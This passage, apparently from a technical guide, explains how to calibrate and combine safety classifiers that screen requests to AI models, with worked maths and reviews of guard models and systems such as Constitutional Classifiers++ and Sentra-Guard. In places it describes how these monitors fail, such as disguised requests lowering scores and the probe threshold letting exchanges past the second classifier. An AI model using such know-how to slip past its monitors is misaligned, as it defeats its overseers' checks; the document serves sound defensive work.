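A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. If half of the training examples were harmful and one request in 1,000 is harmful in deployment, the corrected odds are 9 × (0.001/0.999) = 0.009, or a probability of about 0.9%. The same correction gives different probabilities for the two scores of 0.70. If both classifiers were trained on balanced data, the toxicity score corresponds to a probability of 15% at a base rate of 7%, and the weapons score to 0.23% at a base rate of 0.1%.

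The correction needs no retraining, but it depends heavily on the assumption that each class looks the same in both settings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) illustrates this assumption with a disease outbreak, in which more people have the disease but its symptoms stay the same. The assumption often fails for safety data, because developers deliberately include harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", whereas most real requests are about things like recipes and spreadsheets.

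Suppose 18% of harmful test prompts and 2% of harmless ones score about 0.90, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. If 0.1% of real requests are harmful, a request with that score has a 0.9% probability of being harmful. But if only 0.02% of harmless requests in real traffic score about 0.90, the ratio is 900 and the probability is 47%. Attackers can lower the ratio by disguising their requests. If only 1.8% of harmful requests score about 0.90, and harmless requests match the test set, the ratio is 0.9 and the probability is 0.09%.

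The deployer also has to know the base rate. *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment* (2023) describes ways to estimate it from a classifier's outputs in use and its known error rates. For a single harm category, the calculation is

π_d = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Estimating a harm's base rate from the share of requests flagged works badly when the harm is rare. With a recall of 80%, a false positive rate of 5% and a true base rate of 0.1%, the classifier flags 5.075% of requests. A deployer who believed the false positive rate was 4.9% would estimate a base rate of 0.23%, more than double the truth, and one who believed it was 5.1% would get a negative estimate. Having people label a sample of real traffic is safer, although it takes a lot of labelling.

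### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Even at the right base rate, a classifier's scores may be too extreme or not extreme enough. *Recalibration* replaces each raw score with a probability learned from labelled examples, without changing the classifier. The deployer collects requests that the classifier didn't train on, has people label them, fits a curve from scores to labels, and checks the curve on further labelled requests.

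*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds z by a single number T, the temperature. Software searches for the T with the lowest *log loss*, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. This penalty is very large for confident mistakes. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.50. With T = 3, a score of 0.99 drops to 0.82 because its log-odds fall from 4.60 to 1.53, while a score of 0.50 doesn't change.

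Temperature scaling can't correct a base rate, because it can't move all scores up or down together. It can also badly distort scores that are already low. With T = 3, a weapons score of 0.001 becomes 0.091, which multiplies the expected harm of an ordinary request by 91. The deployer should therefore fit the temperature on data with the training base rate, then apply the base-rate correction.

Skipping temperature scaling also causes large errors. Correcting an overconfident score of 0.99 directly from a balanced mix to a base rate of 0.1% gives a 9% chance of harm. If temperature scaling first reduces the score to 0.82, the same correction gives 0.46%, so a modest change in the score changes the final probability about twentyfold.

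*Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by a, adds b, and converts the result to a probability. Software again chooses a and b by minimising log loss. Temperature scaling is the special case in which a = 1/T and b = 0, and the base-rate correction is the case in which a = 1. Platt scaling can therefore make both corrections at once if the labelled examples come from real traffic. With a = 1/3 and b = −5, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.03.

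*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as a form of binning in which the data determine the edges of the bins. Take five requests with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, of which the second, fourth and fifth are harmful:

1. Order them by score and write 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.
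2. Find neighbours in the wrong order. The second value, 1, is higher than the third, 0.
3. Replace both with their average, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.
4. Repeat until no value is higher than the next one.

Isotonic regression can fit a curve of almost any shape, but in the example it assigns a probability of 1 to any score of 0.7 or more on the evidence of two requests. It also assigns a probability of exactly 0 to any score up to that of the highest-scoring harmless request below the lowest-scoring harmful one. An expected-harm score would then ignore those requests, however severe the harm. Isotonic regression also gives many requests identical scores, so it can lose some of the classifier's ranking.

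*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that isotonic regression does worse than Platt scaling when data are scarce. The scikit-learn documentation advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 labelled examples. For a harm with a base rate of 0.1%, 1,000 random requests would contain one harmful example on average, so the number of harmful examples is a better guide than the total to whether there is enough data.

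The random error in a count of k rare events is about the square root of k. A probability estimated from 10 harmful examples can easily be wrong by 60%, and one estimated from 100 can easily be wrong by 20%. Isotonic regression needs enough examples for each step of its curve, so five steps with 100 harmful examples each would need 500. The figures in the table are rough planning numbers based on this reasoning, not established minimums. Each method also needs at least as many harmless examples.

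| Method | New log-odds or probability | Corrects the base rate | Harmful examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z/T | No | About 30 |
| Platt scaling | az + b | Yes | About 100 |
| Isotonic regression | Rising steps | Yes | About 500 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, finding 100 harmful requests by random sampling requires labelling about 100,000 requests. Fewer labels are needed if reviewers label every high-scoring request and a random sample of the rest. If they sample one in 50 of the low-scoring requests, each sampled request counts 50 times when fitting the calibration curve. Prompts written by testers can supply more harmful examples, but a curve fitted to them is only reliable if real attackers write similar prompts.

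Each harm category needs its own calibration curve. A single curve would mostly fit the common categories, since they supply most of the examples, and could leave scores for a rarer one such as weapons badly wrong. The deployer should check calibration again after combining signals, because even an average of calibrated scores is usually miscalibrated.

### Percentiles and standard scores

A quicker way to make signals look comparable is to convert each one to a percentile, the share of requests that score lower. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 7,000 are toxic and 100 ask for help with weapons. The top 1% on each signal is 1,000 requests. All 1,000 with the highest toxicity scores could be toxic, but at most 100 of the 1,000 with the highest weapons scores could ask for help with weapons. The 99th percentile therefore means something different for each signal, however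 good the classifiers are.

A *standard score* is a signal's score minus its average, divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores vary. Scores for rare harms usually vary little, so small differences from the average become large standard scores. If weapons scores average 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a score of 0.05 becomes 4.8. If toxicity scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20, a score of 0.95 becomes 4.25. A 5% chance of one harm then outranks a 95% chance of another. The conversion doesn't use severity, so it would do the same for a rare and trivial harm, although someone might want this order for weapons because they are more dangerous.

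In one analysis by Hu, each of six general-purpose language models kept the half of its decisions in which it was most confident and would have sent the rest to people. Converting confidence to standard scores within each dataset before choosing that half raised the error rate for three models and lowered it slightly for the other three. The error rate of the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-32B, rose from 4.4% to 11.2%. The test was across datasets, not harm categories, but it shows that putting scores on a common scale can remove useful information.

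Percentiles are still useful for managing workload, for example if a team wants to review the top 0.1% of requests in every category. However, they change with the traffic. During a wave of attacks, a request's percentile can fall because other requests have become more dangerous, even though its own risk is the same.

### How well calibrated guard models are

In 2024, guard models based on language models were poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. It rescaled the probabilities each model assigned to its two possible verdicts, such as "safe" and "unsafe", so that they added up to 1. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for answers, from MD-Judge. Several models made most of their predictions with at least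 90% confidence. The study left out commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, because their scores can't be read directly as probabilities.

Calibration was even less reliable on unusual text. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 but an ECE of 34.9%. When it judged answers to jailbreaks, its ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% depending on which language model had written the answers. A deployer who replaces the main model may therefore need to recalibrate the guard model.

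The 2026 comparison by Lek and colleagues suggests that a different way of training can improve calibration. Most guard models read a text and predict a verdict. LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and estimates how well it could fill them in if the text were safe and if it were unsafe. These two estimates are log-probabilities, and their difference estimates the log-likelihood ratio. LLaDA-Guard converts this ratio to a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so a deployer would need to correct its scores for the real base rate. The table below gives the ECE of four models, in percent.

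| Dataset | LLaDA-Guard | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard | LlamaGuard3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 4.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI moderation | 16.0 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 7.1 |
| XSTest prompts | 5.3 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| SafeRLHF | 4.8 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| BeaverTails | 14.2 | 12.0 | 12.7 | 26.6 |
| XSTest answers | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| PHTest (all harmless) | 15.1 | 23.5 | 23.8 | 7.5 |
| Average | 8.8 | 13.8 | 10.9 | 9.5 |

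LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average, but its lead over the older LlamaGuard3 is small. All four models vary so much between datasets that their averages are a poor guide to how any of them would perform on a particular service. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new method, because the paper compares it with ordinary verdict prediction on the same model only by ranking and F1 scores, not by calibration.

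Lek and colleagues also measured how often each model was wrong with more than 90% confidence. These errors are especially harmful in deployment because reviewers will never see them if the system sends only uncertain requests for review. LLaDA-Guard had a low rate and Qwen3Guard had a substantially higher one, but the team showed the rates only in a chart.

Hu found similar overconfidence in general-purpose language models acting as moderators. On about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, the six models averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy. Their calibration also differed widely between harmful and harmless items, which overall ECE doesn't show. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged almost everything. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest overall ECEs, 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Four dedicated guard models were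 better calibrated on average, with an ECE of about 13% on datasets that didn't overlap with their training data.

Hu then fitted a temperature for each general-purpose model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's ECE, for example, fell from 19.8% to 3.5%. Liu and colleagues had much less success when they fitted temperatures on one dataset, XSTest, and used them on others. The average ECE for prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3% for the original LlamaGuard and didn't change for LlamaGuard3. For MD-Judge, the average ECE for answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

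The most likely explanation is that Hu's two halves came from the same mix of data, as temperature scaling assumes, although the two studies also tested different models. A deployer can therefore expect good results from fitting a temperature on labelled examples of its own traffic, but not from using one that someone else fitted on a public benchmark. Half of the items in Hu's test are harmful, so Hu's temperatures would still need a base-rate correction in use.

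Recalibration can't restore information that the raw scores don't contain. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares ResponseGuard, which returns a score directly, with a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Applying a single temperature to ResponseGuard reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. For the reasoning model, 99.8% of scores were practically 0 or 1. When it was allowed to flag only 1% of harmless content, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its recall. No calibration curve can separate two requests with the same score, so such a model is hard to use in a system that must distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

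In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. They had a language model begin an answer, then finish it in 16 different ways. A second model judged each version, and the share it called unsafe became the training target. The guard model learned to predict that share from the probabilities the language model gave to possible next words at the start of its answer.

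In tests on three language models and three sets of 1,000 prompts, ProbGuard reduced average ECE by 71.9% and the average *Brier score* (the mean squared difference between prediction and target) by 79.6% compared with the best of 13 other methods. The comparison favours ProbGuard because most of the other methods were designed to assess existing text, not to predict how an answer would end. The advantage also varied, and for Llama 3 on one set of prompts, ProbGuard's ECE was 9.89%, slightly worse than the best other method's 9.42%.

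ProbGuard's targets also come from an automated judge, which labeled 5.8% of harmless answers unsafe in a test against existing labels. If 0.1% of answers were truly unsafe and the judge made errors at the same rates, it would label about 5.9% of them unsafe. A guard model that predicted the judge's verdicts perfectly would have a very low ECE against them but overstate the true risk almost sixtyfold.

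## Combining several detectors of the same harm

A service may run two or more detectors for the same harm category, such as one that uses little compute on all traffic and one that uses more on suspicious requests. Their scores are evidence about the same event, so the deployer needs to combine them into one probability. Adding the expected harm from each detector would count the same harm more than once.

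Suppose two weapons detectors score a request at 0.02 and 0.80. Both are calibrated on the traffic of a service where 1% of requests ask for help with weapons. Three common rules give very different answers:

| Rule | Combined probability | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.41 | Only one score applies to this request, and it is equally likely to be either |
| Average the log-odds | 0.22 | Both scores are noisy readings of the same evidence |
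| Add the evidence | 0.89 | The scores rest on independent evidence |

### Where the three answers come from

The average of the probabilities is (0.02 + 0.80)/2 = 0.41. This is the right answer if one detector has failed on this request, perhaps because the text is in a language missing from its training data, and nobody knows which one. The true probability is then equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.80. Under this rule, two detectors can never reinforce each other, so two scores of 0.80 average to 0.80 even if the detectors are independent.

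In log-odds, the scores of 0.02 and 0.80 are −3.89 and +1.39. Their average is −1.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.22. *Every pooling rule has its world*, a 2026 comparison of combination rules, shows that averaging log-odds is exact when both scores reflect the same evidence. That condition probably doesn't hold here, because two calibrated detectors with identical evidence would return the same score. Averaging makes more sense if each score contains some random error, which it reduces.

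The third rule measures how far each score moves the log-odds away from the base rate. A base rate of 1% has log-odds of −4.60. The score of 0.02 is 0.70 above that and the score of 0.80 is 5.98 above it, so together they add 6.68. The total is about 2.09, or a probability of 0.89. With ℓ₀ for the log-odds of the base rate and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for those of the scores, the rule is

combined log-odds = ℓ₀ + (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₀)

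This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the base-rate odds by the likelihood ratio for the pair of scores. If the detectors are independent among harmful requests and among harmless ones, that ratio is the product of the ratios for the single scores, 2.02 and 396. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

The result is higher than either score because even 0.02 is twice the base rate, which makes it weak evidence of harm. A score of 0.005 would be evidence of safety and would lower the combined probability to 0.67.

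Leaving out the base rate causes a large error. Each calibrated score already reflects how rare the harm is, so adding the two log-odds counts the rarity twice. This gives 0.075 instead of 0.89. Adding them would be correct only at a base rate of 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) therefore includes the shared base rate as a separate term in the combined forecast.

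The averaged log-odds equal the base-rate log-odds plus the average of the two pieces of evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as the belief of a hypothetical expert who received evidence of average strength. Adding evidence and averaging log-odds therefore rank requests in the same order, and a deployer who only wants to block the top 0.1% can use either. The two methods give different probabilities, however, so the choice matters when the score is multiplied by a severity.

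Averaging probabilities can rank requests differently from averaging log-odds. A second request that scores 0.30 on both detectors has a combined score of 0.30 under either method. The original request ranks above it when we average probabilities (0.41) but below it when we average log-odds (0.22 after converting back to a probability).

### Correlated errors

Real detectors are rarely independent. Two detectors trained on the same labels might both wrongly flag a chemistry student's question about explosives. The relevant correlation is measured separately among harmful requests and among harmless ones, because the scores of any two good detectors will be correlated across all traffic as both respond to harm.

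A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose n detectors are equally good, and their evidence follows a normal distribution in each group, with a correlation of ρ between any two detectors. The correct total is then the sum of the evidence divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0 gives the adding rule, and a correlation of 1 gives the average of the log-odds. For the scores of 0.02 and 0.80, the answers are:

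| Correlation | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.22 |

The same formula gives an *effective number* of independent detectors, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

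Suppose each of nine safety judges flags a request, and each flag on its own triples the odds of harm. At a base rate of 1%, nine independent flags would raise the probability of harm to 99.5%. If the nine judges together provide only as much evidence as 2.18 independent judges, the probability is only about 10%.

Using different models makes errors less correlated, but they remain far from independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. These judges were choosing the better of two answers, not detecting harm, so the exact figures may not apply to safety classifiers. The correlation between yes-or-no errors is also only a rough stand-in for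 ρ.

Correlation can also be negative, and then even adding the evidence leaves the combined probability too close to the base rate. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) gives an example in which an event depends on two independent causes and each forecaster sees one of them. If the causes are equally important and the base rate is 50%, two forecasts of 0.80 can justify a probability of 0.99, while adding the evidence gives 0.94.

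### Why averaging destroys calibration

If two detectors are calibrated and sometimes disagree, the average of their probabilities is not calibrated. To prove this, let Y be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 otherwise. Let p₁ and p₂ be the detectors' probabilities, p̄ their average, and E the mean over all requests.

1. If p̄ were calibrated, Y − p̄ would average zero among requests with the same p̄, so E[p̄(Y − p̄)] would be zero.
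2. Because p₁ is calibrated, E[p₁Y] = E[p₁²]. The same is true of p₂, so E[p̄Y] = E[p₁² + p₂²]/2.
3. Expanding the square gives E[p̄²] = E[p₁² + 2p₁p₂ + p₂²]/4.
4. Subtracting the third line from the second gives

E[p̄(Y − p̄)] = E[(p₁ − p₂)²]/4

The right-hand side is a quarter of the mean squared difference between the scores. It is zero only if the detectors always agree, so p̄ can't be calibrated if they ever disagree. The proof doesn't assume that the detectors are independent. Unequal weights don't help, because weights of w and 1 − w change the quarter to w(1 − w), which is still positive. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves the general result for any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts.

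The averaged score is *underconfident*, meaning that it is too close to the base rate. Its mean over all traffic still equals the base rate, because the same is true of each detector's score. A positive value of E[p̄(Y − p̄)] therefore means that the rate of harm tends to be above the score where the score is high and below it where the score is low.

Suppose 10,000 of a million requests are harmful, and two independent detectors each catch 80% of the harmful requests and flag 1% of the harmless ones. If calibrated, each detector gives a score of 0.447 to the requests it flags and 0.002 to the rest.

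| Detectors that flag | Requests | Average score | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6,499 | 0.447 | 0.985 |
| One | 22,802 | 0.224 | 0.140 |
| Neither | 970,699 | 0.0020 | 0.0004 |

When both detectors flag a request, it is almost certainly harmful, but the average is only 0.447, so a deployer who blocked at 0.50 would block nothing. The average overstates the risk in the other two rows, and this offsets the understatement over the million requests. Checking the total number of harmful requests would therefore not reveal these errors.

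Averaging remains popular partly because it reduces error. For a single request, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the two detectors minus (p₁ − p₂)²/4, so the reduction grows as the detectors disagree more. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) extends this result to a wide family of accuracy measures and shows that greater disagreement also makes the average more underconfident.

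Another reason averaging can work well is that detectors are often overconfident, as many guard models are. Averaging pulls their scores back towards the base rate, and Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this helps explain its success in practice. However, this pull would exactly offset the overconfidence only by luck. If a deployer recalibrates each detector first, the combination rule only has to account for how the detectors overlap.

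### Making the average more extreme

The usual correction, which forecasters call *extremizing*, is to move the combined probability further from the base rate. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates the reason with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different flip. An expert who sees heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If both see heads, the average of their estimates is still 2/3, but the two flips together justify an estimate of 3/4.

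Averaged log-odds often need extremizing too. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) studied a very similar average and found that it needs extremizing more often than not when forecasters have different amounts of information.

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy, the *beta transform*, replaces the average p̄ with B(p̄), where B(x) is the share of a beta distribution that lies below x. A beta distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. If both are 1, the average doesn't change. If both are 2, B(x) = 3x² − 2x³, which pushes scores above 0.5 towards 1 and scores below 0.5 towards 0.

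Pushing scores away from 0.5 is a mistake for rare harms. With both parameters at 2, the score of 0.447 in the top row of the table falls to 0.42, although 98.5% of those requests are harmful. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue that a weighted average should be moved away from the overall mean, which for a harm category is the base rate. A score of 0.447 is far above a base rate of 1%, so the adjustment should raise it.

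The beta transform can do this if α and β differ. With α = 9 and β = 20, the top row's score rises to 0.94 and the middle row's falls to 0.16, both close to the true shares. But the score for the bottom row, which contains 400 of the 10,000 harmful requests, drops to almost zero, as can happen with isotonic regression. A deployer who fits α and β to labelled examples should therefore check the fit at very low scores as well as near the blocking threshold.

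Gneiting and Ranjan tested the beta transform in a simulation with three calibrated forecasters, who each had some shared and some private information. They fitted the combination rules on 500 cases and tested them on another 500, using a logarithmic score (higher is better). The best single forecaster scored −1.992, the weighted average −1.922 and the beta-transformed average −1.886. Averaging alone produced most of the improvement, even though it made the forecasts underconfident. The forecasts were of a continuous quantity, so the test is weak evidence about rare events.

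### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It combines two detectors of the same harm:

1. A *linear probe* scores every exchange while the main model is writing its answer. A probe is a very small classifier that takes the main model's internal activations as input. The main model computes these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run.
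2. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned for this task.
3. The final score for these exchanges is a weighted average of the two log-odds:

final log-odds = 0.55 × probe log-odds + 0.45 × classifier log-odds

In a month-long trial on live traffic, ending on 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore flagged only about one in every 110 exchanges escalated to it. The flag rate doesn't measure how many of those flags were correct.

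The second classifier can correct a false alarm from the probe. If the probe gives 0.80 and the classifier gives 0.02, the final score is 0.27. But the classifier can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe scores below its threshold, because it only runs on exchanges the probe escalates. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low, which is why the system escalates many more exchanges than it flags.

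Because the weights add up to 1, the final score treats the two detectors as noisy readings of the same evidence. If their evidence is partly independent, the score is underconfident. This doesn't matter if the system only compares the score with a threshold, since Anthropic can set the threshold to account for it.

To test whether combining detectors helps, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get dangerous information. They compared a small classifier based on Haiku 4.5, an extra-small classifier about a third of its size, the probe, and weighted averages of the scores from pairs of these detectors. They set each system's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe and the small classifier together let through far fewer harmful answers than either did alone. Pairing the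 small and extra-small classifiers brought only a modest gain, even though that pair takes more compute to run.

The team's explanation is that the probe and the small classifier make more independent errors. Their scores had a lower rank correlation than those of the two separate classifiers, meaning that they ordered the exchanges less similarly. This fits the theory, since less correlated detectors can add more to each other. However, the team measured the correlation between scores, not errors. Some attempts failed to produce a harmful answer, and two accurate detectors would both score those lower. The correlation also covers only attempted misuse, so it doesn't show whether the detectors raise false alarms on the same harmless requests.

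The comparison is also somewhat too favourable to combinations, because the team chose each pair's weights to minimise successful attacks on the test set itself. The team could put all the weight on the better detector, so a pair could hardly do worse than that detector alone. This could explain part of the modest gain from pairing the two separate classifiers. It probably matters little for pairing the probe with the small classifier, since equal weights worked nearly as well as the best ones.

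The paper doesn't explain why the deployed system uses weights of 0.55 and 0.45, or compare averaging log-odds with averaging probabilities or any other rule. Its evidence supports combining a probe with a separate classifier more than it supports this formula.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system that chooses between the two detectors instead of blending their scores. It uses the probe when the probe's score is very high or very low, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the remaining 8% of cases. The combined system had a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the margin of error was wide. Ignoring the probe's score in uncertain cases loses little if the score is weak evidence there.

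### The mean of four judges in SRD-GUARD

*SRD-GUARD* has four language models rate the user's prompt and five rewrites that state the request more directly, then averages the four ratings for each version. It blocks the request if the prompt or any rewrite averages at least 6 out of 10. If all six averages are below 3, it passes the prompt on unchanged. Otherwise, it adds a safety warning and passes on either the original or the highest-scoring rewrite. If one model rates a prompt 10 and the other three rate it 4, the average is 5.5, which isn't enough to block it.

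One test used a single judge, Llama3-8B, instead of all four. Wrongful refusals of harmless but sensitive-looking prompts rose from 8% to 37% with one main model and from 12% to 50% with another. But Llama3-8B tends to give unusually high ratings, so the test shows that the four together did better than one particularly strict judge, not whether one of the other three would have done as well alone.

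Another test varied the number of judges:

| Judges | Harmful prompts stopped | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 37% |
| 2 | 71% | 17% |
| 3 | 74% | 26% |
| 4 | 85% | 8% |
| 5 | 66% | 32% |

Adding a fifth judge, Phi-3-Mini, made both figures much worse. If the judges were equally good and their errors were independent, results should improve steadily as judges are added. A judge that was merely stricter or more lenient than the rest would normally improve one figure and worsen the other, so Phi-3-Mini's ratings were probably less accurate, and the equal average gave them as much weight as the other judges' ratings.

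The figures for four judges are identical to the main results for the same main model and type of prompt. If the developers chose four judges because of this test, the main results are too optimistic, for the same reason as with Anthropic's tuned weights. *SRD-GUARD* also doesn't compare the mean with other rules, such as the median or the highest rating, or measure how correlated the judges' errors are.

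### The weighted sum in Sentra-Guard

*Sentra-Guard* combines the outputs of a classifier, a similarity search and a language-inference model in a weighted sum. This resembles averaging probabilities, except that similarity to known attacks isn't a probability. The paper doesn't give the weights.

The system's most useful feature is sending prompts to a human reviewer when the detectors disagree, because that is when the combined score depends most on the choice of rule. When two detectors both return 0.80 at a base rate of 1%, every rule in this section gives at least 0.80. When they return 0.02 and 0.80, the result can be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.89, depending on assumptions that the deployer may be unable to check. But the paper describes the review step inconsistently. In the text, a prompt goes to a reviewer whenever the detectors disagree, but the accompanying algorithm first blocks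 everything above the threshold and checks only the rest for disagreement. Under the algorithm, a harmless prompt that one detector badly overrates could be refused automatically instead of reaching a reviewer.

*Sentra-Guard* reports 99.98% accuracy on its main test, with one miss among 24,145 harmful prompts. The language-inference model alone reached 88.76%. The developers attribute the higher accuracy to combining the three detectors, but they didn't report results for the classifier or the similarity search alone. The classifier had trained on prompts from the same collection as the test, so it might have scored almost as well without the other two.

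The test itself may also be unreliable, because the developers tuned the blocking threshold on the same collection. They say they set aside 15% of it for testing, which would be about 4,200 prompts if the collection has the 28,000 that its name suggests. A test with 24,145 harmful prompts would then have included many that were used to train the classifier. Accuracy was at least 98.9% on three outside collections, but those tests also used the complete system, so they don't isolate the weighted sum's contribution.

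## Combining detectors of different harms

A toxicity classifier and a weapons classifier detect different harms, unlike two weapons classifiers. A request can be toxic, ask for help with weapons, do both or do neither, and a rule for combining the two scores has to reduce these four possibilities to one number or decision.

### Mean, maximum and at least one

Three simple rules give these results for requests A and B. "Label" here covers jailbreaking as well as the harm categories.

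| Rule | A | B | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.18 | Expected share of the four labels that apply |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.50 | Probability of the most likely label |
| At least one | 0.92 | 0.60 | Probability that one or more labels apply, if they are independent |

A's four scores add up to 1.6, which is the average number of labels for requests like A, whether or not the labels are independent. Dividing by four gives the mean, 0.40, which isn't the probability that A is toxic, that A is a jailbreak attempt or that A breaks at least one rule. The mean also depends on how many classifiers the deployer runs. If the deployer added six classifiers that all gave B a score of 0, B's mean would fall from 0.18 to 0.07, but the probability that B asks for help with weapons would still be 0.50.

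The probability that at least one label applies is between the highest score and the sum of the scores, however much the labels overlap. It equals the sum if the labels never overlap, and the highest score if the less likely labels apply only to requests that also have the most likely one, as with OpenAI's "harassment" and the narrower "threatening harassment".

The at-least-one rule uses the formula for the probability of any violation and includes the jailbreak score. The formula assumes that the labels are independent, which is doubtful for A because people who disguise a request are more likely to want to misuse the answer. If the labels tend to occur together, the true probability is below 0.92.

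Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues (2010), in *Aggregation Functions. Means*, call a rule "internal" if its result lies between its lowest and highest inputs, and "disjunctive" if its result is never below the highest input. The mean is internal, the at-least-one rule is disjunctive, and the maximum is both. For four scores of 0.10, an internal rule returns 0.10 and the at-least-one rule returns 0.34. The higher figure makes sense for separate harms because each harm is another way the request could break the rules.

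### Why changing the rule does not supply severity

All three rules put A first, although B's expected harm is about 135 times as high. Hardly any other rule that treats the four signals alike would do better. Suppose A's weapons score were 0.02 instead of 0. Sorted from highest to lowest, A's scores would then be 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.02, each at least as high as the score in the same position for B (0.50, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.02). Any rule must then rank A at least as high as B if it has two properties that Grabisch and colleagues define: monotonicity (the result never falls when an input rises) and symmetry (the result doesn't depend on which input is which).

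A few symmetric rules do rank B first when A has its actual weapons score of 0. For example, multiplying the four scores gives 0 for A and 0.0001 for B, but multiplication also lets a low toxicity score cancel a high weapons score. A rule has to treat weapons and toxicity scores differently to rank B first for a good reason.

### A threshold for each category

One way to combine detectors of different harms is to flag a request if any score reaches the threshold for its own category. OpenAI's moderation service combines its 13 category flags this way. In its code library for developers, OpenAI defines the overall flag as "Whether any of the below categories are flagged".

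OpenAI's category flags don't all use a cutoff of 0.5. *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an image that OpenAI flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. The Mozilla.ai wrapper rejects whatever OpenAI flags, so it would reject this image while returning a score well below its own threshold of 0.5.

Developers who generate text with OpenAI's models can also request moderation results with each answer, one set for the prompt and one for the answer. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. A developer who blocks every answer when either it or its prompt is flagged will therefore sometimes block the main model's refusals.

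*PGuard* applies the flag-if-any rule to 29 categories, with separate thresholds for prompts and answers and for text and images. It can score an answer after every token (a word or part of a word) as the main model writes it. The application can then log a flag, interrupt the answer, steer it, or send the content to a slower guard model. If it interrupts at the first flag, a long answer has more chances to cause a false alarm than a short one. *PGuard* has an average F1 score of 83.6 on text prompts with one main model, close to that of separate guard models, but this score measures how well the detector works, not how flag-if-any compares with other rules.

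Category thresholds can reflect severity. With s again as the severity of a category and c as the harm of a wrongful refusal, the break-even threshold is c/(s + c). Suppose a wrongful refusal is as bad as ten insults, so that c is 10:

| Category | Severity | Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Misuse | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Weapons help | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

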